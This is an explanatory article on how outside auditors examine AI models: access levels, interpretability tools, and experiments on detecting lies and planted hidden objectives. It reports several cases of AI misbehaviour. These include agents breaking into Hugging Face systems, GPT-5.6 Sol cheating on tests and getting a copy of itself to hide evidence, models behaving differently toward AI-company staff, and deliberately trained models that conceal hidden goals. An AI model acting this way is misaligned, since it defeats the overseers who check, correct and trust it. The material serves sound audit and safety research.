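# What external auditors can see inside AI models: access levels, read-only access and separation

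## What an auditor can look at in an AI model

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety claims, by people outside the company. Many of the most capable models run only on their developers' servers, so outsiders see only what the developer agrees to show. Ordinary customers see the model's answers, while an auditor may also get the reasoning text the model produces before it answers, the numbers it computes along the way, and the company's files on how it built and tested the model. What an audit can establish depends heavily on how much of this material the auditor gets.

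Auditors, also called evaluators or assessors, work for nonprofits, commercial firms and governments. METR, a nonprofit, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from the leading labs, but that critics point to personal ties between its staff and those labs. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside groups that are to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

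### From a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The largest models have trillions of weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an algorithm adjusts the weights during training when the model makes mistakes. They stay fixed once training ends.

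*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of" to show non-experts how a model arrives at "Rome". Software first splits the text into tokens, the word-pieces that the model works with. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download, "Colosseum" alone is split into four tokens. In a commercial product, the developer usually adds a system prompt with standing instructions before the user's text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who records the complete input can check whether a refusal stems from one of those instructions or from a real lack of ability.

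The model then maps each token to a long list of numbers. At each layer, it computes a new list for every token position, using the fixed weights and the lists at that position and earlier ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each list, so a ten-token prompt produces about 6.5 million activations.

Activations can't be understood by eye, so auditors use tools to interpret them. One tool, the logit lens, takes the scoring step that normally follows the model's last layer and applies it to an earlier layer, turning that layer's state into a ranking of tokens. When Lincroft and colleagues did this with a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the layer 20 state at the word "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. This shows that information about the tower's location is present at that point, but not that the model goes on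 to use it.

Auditors can also use a probe, a small model trained to detect a property from a larger model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With only the model's answers, the auditor can do no more than collect examples and look for pandering, but access to activations lets the auditor train a classifier to tell whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it. This is stronger evidence than any number of examples, but it depends on the quality of the classifier, since a better one might have found the signal.

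After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. Writing $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and its log-probability is $\log p_i$. An auditor who records these scores sees the runners-up to "Rome" and how close they came. This matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a reply that the developer has forbidden begins with a token whose probability is 1 in 10,000. An auditor who receives only text would have to draw some 10,000 replies to expect to see it once, whereas the log-probability is there after a single run. The catch is that the auditor must know which token to look for.

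Software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Many current models write out intermediate steps this way before they reply. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers often show customers only a summary of it or nothing at all, but an auditor may get the raw version. Charnock and colleagues suggest using it to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or didn't fully try, and to catch dangerous lines of reasoning.

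The answer comes last, and it may not come from the model alone. Many developers use filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests before they reach the model and dangerous replies before they reach the user. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot study the filters and the model separately.

A gradient is a set of slopes, one for each weight or each number in the input, that shows how much a chosen score would change if that number changed slightly. Developers use gradients during training to improve the weights. Auditors can use them to find inputs that make the model fail, although this is harder with text than with images because words don't change in small steps. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Auditors can use it to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to train away comes back.

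A checkpoint is a saved version of the model from one point in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outside tests often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI, however, reports giving outside testers early checkpoints when they assessed GPT-5.

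### Internals, written reasoning and records

A model's internals are its weights and what it computes from them. Its reasoning trace is output, like its answer, so an auditor who reads only the trace has not examined the internals. People easily confuse the trace with the internals because it reads like a record of thinking.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects experiments in which a model's account of its reasoning did not match its computation. In one, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Another experiment tested the reasoning that models write before they answer, which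 might be more accurate than an explanation given afterwards. The researchers put a hint at the answer in the prompt, and the models usually followed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

How much this counts against a trace depends on what one expects of an explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reasonably objects that a trace is a compressed account, so leaving out one influence may make it incomplete without making it false. The research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews is also mixed. Traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the task right, but a model can keep writing long after it has chosen an answer. A trace should therefore be better evidence about a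 long, hard task than about the Colosseum question, which the model can answer without written steps.

An auditor also cannot assume that traces will stay as informative as they have been. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be, and found small differences in behaviour, with more cautious answers for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their traces that they recognised the person. In newer ones this is "no longer visible", Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

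An auditor can also examine the developer's training data, source code, internal test results, logs and incident reports, and ask staff about what they know but never wrote down. An auditor can do serious work with this evidence without looking inside the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week, on-site review of whether OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by gaming the measure) are any good. The sheer volume of records can be a problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors most need access to people.

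### The colours of the box

Writers on audits usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, terms borrowed from security and software testing. Later papers draw on definitions from Casper and colleagues. An auditor with black-box access can write inputs for the system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers the developer's records.

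The same paper also describes an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which auditors can run any process on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. This is a generous form of structured access, the general term for controlled use of a model that stays on the developer's servers. Most auditors have had far less access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, found that outside auditors were often limited to black-box access and dependent on the developer's discretion.

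Papers define "white-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box unless the auditor can also choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. *Frontier AI Auditing* places custom fine-tuning outside these categories, alongside source code and logs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs and prompts of a deployed system but nothing from inside the model. Readers of an audit report therefore need a list of what the auditor could do, because they can learn very little from the term "grey-box access" alone.

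### Reading and intervening

The colours don't indicate whether the auditor only observes or also changes something. Lincroft and colleagues use this distinction to divide the techniques for studying a model's internals. Observational techniques, such as the logit lens, read the internal state without changing it. Interventional techniques change it and measure the effect on the output.

One example of an intervention is activation patching, which takes three runs. The first runs the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The second runs it on a matching sentence about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum sentence, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that single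 activation was enough to change the answer. Reading the activations alone could not have shown this, because a model may hold information that it never uses.

The line between reading and intervening runs through every colour of box:

| What the auditor does | Reads or changes | Colour for Charnock and colleagues | Colour for Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and records answers | Reads | Black | Black |
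| Switches off the safety filters | Changes the model's surroundings | Black | Not listed |
| Records log-probabilities | Reads | Grey | Grey |
| Records activations | Reads | Grey | Grey if partial, white if full |
| Fine-tunes on the auditor's own data | Changes the weights | Grey | White |
| Computes gradients | Reads | White | White |
| Overwrites activations during a run | Changes that run only | White | White |
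| Copies the weights | Reads | Not listed | White |

One scheme puts fine-tuning in the same colour category as log-probabilities, but fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the developer handed over. A finding about the altered model needs further argument before it applies to the original. Patching is milder because the change lasts only until the run ends. Read-only access is not necessarily safe, as the last row of the table shows, because copying the weights leaves the model unchanged but gives away the whole model.

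### What developers fear

Theft of the weights is the most serious concern, and keeping them on the developer's servers only partly protects against it. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would be of little use to a thief, while other numbers, such as the products of weights and activations, might let someone reconstruct the weights. A rule that only bars weights from leaving the servers can therefore block low-risk disclosures and still allow riskier ones.

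Trade secrets can leak through much more limited access. Log-probabilities can be enough to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people have extracted training data and trained imitations of a model using only question-and-answer access. They add that deeper access helps more with some audit questions than others. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers, and the point seems fair.

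Privacy is a concern wherever training data or logs contain personal information. Access could also endanger the public, because auditors sometimes test versions of a model without its usual refusals, and a dishonest auditor could use such a version in a cyberattack. Finally, the company has to build the interface, vet the auditors and answer their questions, and Charnock and colleagues observe that the few employees who know how to do this may not have the time.

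## The access levels in use

Many early proposals for AI audits did not specify what the auditor should see. Casper and colleagues addressed this gap in a 2024 paper. Some companies wanted to limit auditors to a model's answers. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

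Its case against relying on answers starts with the fact that a model has too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor can only try a sample. The auditor chooses the sample, so the results depend on guesses about where the problems are. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, so tests without that trigger will miss it, however many the auditor runs. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw. An auditor can therefore use queries to prove that a failure exists, but not to rule one out without further assumptions.

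The paper then matches each kind of access to the techniques it allows. An auditor who can only send queries can run test sets, write attacks by hand and try attacks that worked on other models. Token probabilities help the auditor steer a search towards a bad output, though less directly than gradients do. An auditor with access to weights and activations can also attack the model's internal state.

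Researchers produced some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 without inside access to either model. They computed the attacks on an openly available model and then used them on the closed ones. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that many black-box attacks are indirectly white-box attacks. An auditor with only query access can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access. They acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that the tools for interpreting internals are imperfect. They make a good case that deeper access adds techniques without removing any, but that doesn't mean every audit needs it. The colour labels also don't specify how much access to request for a particular audit. Two papers from January 2026 tried to address this with numbered levels.

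### Model access, information and time

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose a definition that separates access into three parts: what the auditor can do with the model, what the developer tells the auditor about it, and how long the auditor has.

The scale for model access runs from no access before release through black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Black-box access includes queries and a switch for the safety filters. It can also include raw reasoning traces, checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access includes some of the model's internal numbers, the filters' responses and control over how the software picks each token. White-box access includes direct testing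 of the filters.

Information covers four subjects: training data, the deployment set-up, the developer's own evaluations and its safety measures. Each has a minimal, a substantial and a comprehensive step. For evaluations, the developer makes only assertions about its results at the minimal step. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. At the substantial step, the developer describes its methods, including sample sizes and confidence intervals. At the comprehensive step, the auditor reads the full internal reports and the transcripts of the developer's attempts to make its model misbehave.

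Auditors' time with a model ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days. In one to three weeks, auditors can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer audit takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change during the audit, so that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

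More access in one respect can partly make up for less in another. For example, an auditor who is short of time benefits from log-probabilities, which give steadier estimates from fewer samples. Extra documents do not help that auditor much, since there is no time to read them. Documents also cannot replace access to the model's internals, because a backdoor can remain very hard to find through queries even if the auditor has the whole training set.

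### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, filters on or off | Log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, filter responses, fine-tuning on the auditor's data | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to filters |
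| Training data | Excluded topics, topics with both harmless and harmful uses, intended behaviour, areas of safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt, the model's tools and permissions | Non-public tool and data connections, sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's evaluations | Assertions about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
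| Safety measures | List of measures; design and measured performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor update or low-risk model | Significant jump in capability | Step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |
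| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is the authors' interpretation of the Code. "Best practice" means what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce serious risks, "the state of the art" means the forefront of research and practice, and "more innovative" means anything beyond that. The authors assigned the levels based on the access companies had publicly said they gave outsiders. They found precedents for much of AL2, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data, and call the level "clearly within reach". For AL3, they knew of no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. The mapping could therefore be wrong wherever companies grant more access than they disclose, and it will become outdated as practice changes. The authors also warn that following best practice,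 or even the state of the art, does not necessarily satisfy the Code.

The short descriptions of the access levels don't fully match the lists of what each level includes. AL1 is described as giving auditors "minimal information", but its list includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which the same paper classes as substantial information. The paper includes them in AL1 because the Code expects evaluators to judge whether safeguards work. AL2 is described as giving "substantial information" but adds nothing on training data, because the paper found no company that had disclosed more. The paper also describes AL1 as leaving auditors too little time to design their own tests, even though it has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. Because of these mismatches, an agreement that specifies "AL2" should have the full list attached.

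### The four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level combines a typical duration and type of access with the sort of conclusion they can support.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface, with reasoning traces, logits and a switch for the filters; a little internal information | Tests of this system found no sign of a particular danger |
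| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs, records of computing use, safety documents, past incidents, some training data; staff interviews | The developer's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure in the case examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | The developer has no large undisclosed training runs |
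| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The developer is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to evade them |

Audits at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch errors but are unlikely to catch fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mostly on direct evidence, such as rerunning a sample of the developer's tests and using statistical signatures to confirm that the audited model is the one the public uses. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively lying. AAL-3 is designed to expose most concealment if the monitoring equipment is sound. AAL-4 audits do not depend even on that assumption and are intended for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United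 States and China.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. AAL-1 concerns a single system, so an auditor may correctly conclude that a developer's flagship product is well controlled and still miss an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The reasons are mostly practical. In January 2026, AAL-1 matched the best existing practice, and the authors put its cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, at $1 million or more, if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and guessed that either would cost several million dollars a year.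 They stress that these figures are very uncertain, and they don't try to settle which developers need which level. Still, there is good reason to go beyond AAL-1 when the stakes are high, because a sceptic has little cause to accept an audit that depends so heavily on the developer's word.

### Access granted and assurance reached

The AL scale grades the access a developer grants, so both sides can agree on the level before work starts. The AAL scale grades the assurance a finished audit provides, which also depends on the audit's scope, methods and evidence. If a developer granted AL3 access to one model for six weeks and the auditor spent that time running standard tests through the interface, the audit would reach AAL-1 at best, despite the generous access.

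Someone arranging an audit can first decide what it should establish, then work out what access that requires. To establish that a developer followed its own release procedure, for example, they would need an AAL-2 audit, with decision records and interviews. They could use the lists by Charnock and colleagues to write the technical part of the request, but even full AL3 access would not be enough by itself, because it includes no interviews and no records of who approved a release.

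### A worked example: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR access through an interface to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, along with raw reasoning traces. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that "railfree" means helpful-only, with the system's guardrails also off. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores, information about internal incidents, updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier pilot study of the company's risks, and a guide to setting up Codex, its software for running its models as coding agents.

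The model access in this grant belongs at AL1, though it may not meet that level in full. METR had queries, raw traces and a version without safeguards, but it lists no checkpoints from earlier in training. It also lists no log-probabilities, activations or fine-tuning, so the grant can't be AL2. Charnock and colleagues count everything METR had as black-box access. Under the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the raw traces make it grey-box access, and the version without safeguards counts as outside-the-box access.

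The information METR received was uneven. AL1 calls for a list of the types of incident the developer tracks, but METR learned about actual incidents, which *Frontier AI Auditing* does not call for until AAL-2. The questionnaire answers are assertions, the lowest step on the scale. METR lists nothing about training data. The Codex guide is harder to place because Charnock and colleagues rank the design of agent software as comprehensive information, but a set-up guide may reveal much less.

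METR does not say how long it had the model. Its readers therefore can't tell whether the grant met the 20-day minimum for AL1.

METR used this access to try to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gave about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range where the test is reliable. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Relying on the developer's figures is typical of AAL-1. Deeper model access probably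 wouldn't have solved the problem, which was deciding how to count the cheating and having few long tasks without it. More time to build tasks that are harder to cheat on might have helped more.

In one type of incident that OpenAI disclosed to METR, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and that the company had shared them. But it added that if later models appeared to misbehave less, they might only have become better at evading the monitors, and that an auditor would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems to find out.

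None of the three aspects covers the right to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Other outsiders had different access to the same model. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version with the filters for biological risks switched off. The UK AI Security Institute had full reasoning traces for Sol but not for the older models it used as a baseline, so comparisons that depend on traces call for caution. The system card also summarises METR's evaluation but leaves out the list of what METR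 received. It links METR's judgement about Sol's research ability partly to the incident reports, whereas METR itself cited the benchmark scores and the trend. The auditor's own report is therefore a better source for grading an audit.

### Where the levels break down

Neither scheme has a level for an auditor who may read a model's internals but not change anything. Charnock and colleagues list some activations as grey-box access but leave them out of AL2 and include them only in AL3, together with gradients and the ability to alter the model's internal state. Since each level includes the ones below, a developer that let an auditor record every activation but refused fine-tuning would stay at AL1, the same level as one that showed only text. *Frontier AI Auditing* comes a little closer because its colours leave fine-tuning out, but its assurance levels don't separate reading from changing.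 For example, an auditor at AAL-2 gets a partial view of the internals and can also remove all the safeguards.

Limited time is the other weak point. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. A week is too short to meet AL1, however deep the access. A developer could give an auditor access to gradients for five days and truthfully advertise a white-box audit, even though the auditor would barely have had time to get the tools working.

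The authors accept that a company may offer different levels of access in different aspects, and recommend using their taxonomy as a menu. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* likewise treats its three labels as coarse shorthand, since an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt. An access agreement should therefore list model access, information and time separately, give the number of working days, and specify whether the auditor may read or change each item.

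## Which audit questions need access to model internals

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, access to model internals was essential for some audit questions and nearly useless for others, and in a few tests it made the auditor's results worse.

### Measuring what access is worth

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published the most systematic of these experiments. They give the auditor three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and compute (the size of the auditor's detection model). Most earlier studies limited only one of these, so they could not show whether an auditor without access to internals could compensate by making more queries.

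The researchers choose a property whose true value they know, such as whether a reply is a lie. They train a probe to predict that property from whatever the auditor is allowed to see, and score it on examples left out of training. They repeat this 64 times for every combination of resources, with different random settings each time. If $P(\ell, n, p)$ is the best score for access level $\ell$, $n$ queries and a probe with $p$ parameters, all the combinations with the same $P$ form a level curve, like a contour line on a map. If a curve connects a point with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, access and queries can replace each other at that score.

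| Task | Models examined | Queries | Probe size (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
| Detect a falsified response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, including the earliest layer |
| Detect a lie | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one hidden layer |

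Only a researcher who already has full access and the right answers can draw these curves, so they can help plan audits but not carry them out. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, for example how often a hiring tool recommends men and women. With $f(x)$ for the prediction and $a$ for the group, it is

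$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a=0]\,\right|$$

Goyal and colleagues trained their 1,650 classifiers on artificial data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. They used 1,155 to train the probe, 242 to tune it and 253 to test it. The lowest level of access covered only the yes-or-no prediction. The next added the raw score behind it, and further levels added the hidden layers between input and output, starting nearest the output.

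A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the difficulty is in estimating those averages. If an auditor simply compares the averages from $n$ queries, half for each group, the standard error can be as high as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four queries and 0.1 for 100. An auditor with a question about discrimination should negotiate for a high query limit before asking for activations.

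### Falsified responses

In the next task, a dishonest developer received one query but returned the model's response to a different one. To make the swap hard to detect, the researchers searched a pool of inputs for the one closest to the original query that the model gave the opposite prediction for, with similar confidence. The auditor had to judge from a single query and response whether the response was genuine.

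The metric is AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Auditors who saw only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is next to the input, so it probably keeps information about it that later layers have lost. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little, and larger probes rarely helped.

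Even with those gains, the average was only about 0.69, so access to internals made detection possible but not dependable. The dishonest developer in this experiment also passed on real activations from the wrong query rather than inventing them. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing consistent activations across several layers would be harder than changing an answer. That seems right, but they didn't test it, and an auditor would still need separate proof that the records are authentic.

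The fairness and falsification results both come from tiny networks with five input features. They are good evidence about the logic of each question, but they only weakly indicate how large the effects would be in a frontier model.

### Lies

The lie-detection task used four downloadable language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a system prompt with instructions to be honest or to deceive, then had to say whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. There were about 450 statements and at least 5,000 transcripts per model. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

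The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. On average, thirty times as much data did not make up for the missing layer. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For this question, a developer could grant access to one layer and withhold the rest without weakening the audit much.

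The value of access varied by model. From the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. Mistral's model was also the only one where deeper layers kept helping and where more data could replace them. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

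The comparison probably overstates how much access to internals helps, because the text-only probe received only compressed word counts for the question and the reply. A real auditor could have a language model read both in full.

A larger problem was that the same probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, such as denying knowledge of an answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, or picking a different answer from the one the model gave under neutral conditions. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance. Scores on that kind of lie were highest with log-probabilities and fell slightly when hidden layers were added. For probes that used hidden layers, more training data also slightly lowered most scores on these new kinds of lie.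 The probe had probably learned, in part, to recognise when a model was under instructions to lie. An auditor of a commercial model rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is more relevant than 0.99.

### A model with a hidden objective

A lie detector needs labelled examples of lies, but auditors often don't know what problem they are looking for. Researchers study this situation with auditing games, in which one team plants a problem in a model and other teams investigate without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that grades answers during training, and then trained the language model not to reveal this.

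*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth had neither and could only query the model through an interface, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes much of the success to the data, noting that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of it. No team had the training data with only an interface to the model, so nobody knows whether that would have been enough. An auditor who cites this result to justify a request for activations should also ask for a searchable sample of the training data, and perhaps ask for the sample first.

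Good access also didn't guarantee success. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

### Searching for hidden behaviour with and without internals

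Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later compared the tools directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word that it would never say, another followed a coded instruction in its prompt, and a third answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller AI model played the auditor and had to guess the secret.

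The two strongest methods used only text. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model complete it. The other method has the model write the user's next message, because a model that has learned to conceal information in its own replies may still reveal it when writing as the user. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender, but did much worse on the secret word. They count as black-box access, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them, so an auditor has to request them specifically.

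White-box tools, which read a model's internals, also helped, though less. The researchers tried the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. These tools can fail when a model refuses a direct question without representing the secret in its activations. In a first draft of the work, they did unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its small, narrow training set had left artificial patterns in the activations. The researchers fixed this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat data. The same flaw could inflate the results of any experiment in which researchers plant a secret in a model and then look for it in the internals.

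AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B covering 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on coding tests. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

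With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for techniques such as prefilling. White-box tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit. Those versions had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On versions with the stronger kind, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

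How much white-box tools helped depended on the behaviour. One version argued against AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The investigator spotted this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, but in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools. Another version gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the investigator spot this, but having the model write user messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the training method.

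Part of the shortfall arose because the investigator didn't make good use of the evidence it had. On a version that cheated by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests. That was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to get better at using such evidence as they improve, and much stronger agents than Haiku 4.5 are now available.

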